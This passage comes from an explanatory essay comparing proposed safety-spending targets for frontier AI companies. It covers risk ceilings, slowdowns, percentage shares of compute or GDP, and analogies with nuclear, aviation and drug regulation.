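Lifland and colleagues would ultimately prefer to limit risk directly. They suggest a ceiling of about 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan calculates that a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. Three companies at the ceiling would together create a risk of about 30% in a year and 40% in 17 months. A risk ceiling would not set a safety share. A company could meet it by spending more on safety, slowing down, or choosing a safer but less efficient design.

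### Amodei's argument about time

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doesn't set a percentage for safety either. He asks companies to slow down and make "wise use of the time we gain".

Extra time can have much the same effect as a larger share. Suppose safety research gets a constant 5% of a company's compute, and that compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario. If takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18, safety researchers get more than four times as much compute in total. But a slowdown might not help safety, for example if a company used the extra time only to sell more of its existing models.

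People disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei thinks that it is possible to build AI safely and that stopping development would be neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have that large a lead over China, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

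Under IFP's proposal, regulators would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company would have reason to move compute and staff to making such research safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI, only if it crossed a threshold. The right safety share could therefore be quite low today and much higher in a year.

### The same company under different targets

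The table lists the proposals that include a percentage.

| Proposal | What counts as safety | Share of what | Target | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | R&D on safety and ethical use, including bias and robustness | Each company's or public funder's AI R&D budget | At least 33% | Judgement about the stakes |
| Jones | Anything that reduces existential risk from AI | GDP | 8.1% on average | Cost-benefit model with a units problem |
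| Growiec and Prettner | Removing the risk entirely | Consumption, every year | At least 10% | The most that safety would be worth |
| Gan | Safety research | One company's compute | 15% if constant | A chosen limit on lost services |
| Lifland and colleagues | Published safety research | One company's compute | 25% | An example |

A third of the R&D budget can be less than the 25% of all compute that Lifland and colleagues suggest. In Gan's starting scenario, R&D takes 55% of the company's compute, so if compute stands in for the R&D budget, a third of it is 18% of all compute. The limits that Lifland and colleagues propose also shrink R&D to 30% of all compute, so safety would make up 83% of the remaining R&D compute.

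Jones's average of 8.1% is the smallest percentage in the table, but it would require the most money from the United States, about $2.3 trillion a year. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects the world to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026. No AI company could pay that much out of its research budget, so a campaigner who quotes "8%" as a target for companies would be asking for something quite different from what Jones calculated.

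### Nuclear plants and aircraft

People often defend a high safety share by pointing to industries that take danger seriously. Russell, for example, has remarked that nearly all the effort in nuclear power goes into safety. Suppose a quarter of the cost of a nuclear plant paid for safety, and someone proposed 25% for AI on that basis. They would first have to decide which total the 25% applies to. A plant's cost is mostly construction, and the closest equivalent in AI is spending on data centres. A quarter of the largest technology companies' capital spending on AI in 2025 would have been about $66 billion, while a quarter of the leading developers' research spending would have been about $7.5 billion.

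What another industry spends on proven safety equipment also can't show how much AI safety research is worthwhile. A nuclear plant's owner can work out what a given level of safety costs because engineers know what a containment building or a backup pump does. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system smarter than its developers will do what they intend, so much of the money for AI safety would pay for research that may fail.

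Nuclear regulators also set safety standards rather than a spending share, and the cost depends on what it takes to meet them. If better engineering halved that cost, the share spent on safety would fall, but a plant would be just as safe. Bengio and colleagues cite nuclear energy, medicines and finance as evidence that government oversight can reduce risk, but they don't base their proposed one-third share on any of them.

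Aviation has a clearer standard. Lifland and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Their own ceiling of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, for a disaster that could kill everyone instead of one planeload of people. They accept this much risk because they doubt that companies could do much better during a fast takeoff. The comparison shows how much risk they would tolerate, but not what share of spending would have to go to safety to meet the aviation standard.

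### Drug regulators and AI safety institutes

Amodei has also compared AI with medicines, and the obvious comparison for a government's AI safety institute is the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA spends several billion dollars a year, while the UK's AI Security Institute had about 50 technical safety staff by McAleese's count in 2025. These figures suggest governments put far less into checking AI than into checking drugs. But the comparison has several weaknesses as a guide to how large an institute should be.

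The FDA also regulates food, medical devices and tobacco, so only part of its budget pays for work on medicines. That part covers thousands of products, while an AI safety institute concentrates on a few frontier models. The FDA also has more authority, since a company can't sell a new drug in the United States without its approval, whereas Britain's institute can't keep a model off the market. If the institute had the FDA's budget but not its authority, it could do more testing, but companies could still ignore the results.

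More importantly for the safety share, drug companies run the clinical trials and pay for most of the testing themselves, while the regulator mainly reviews the evidence. The FDA's budget therefore leaves out most of what the industry spends on finding out whether drugs are safe. The trials also test whether a drug works, so they are dual-purpose, like training a chatbot on people's ratings. Anyone copying the drug industry's safety share would first have to decide how much of each trial to count as safety spending.
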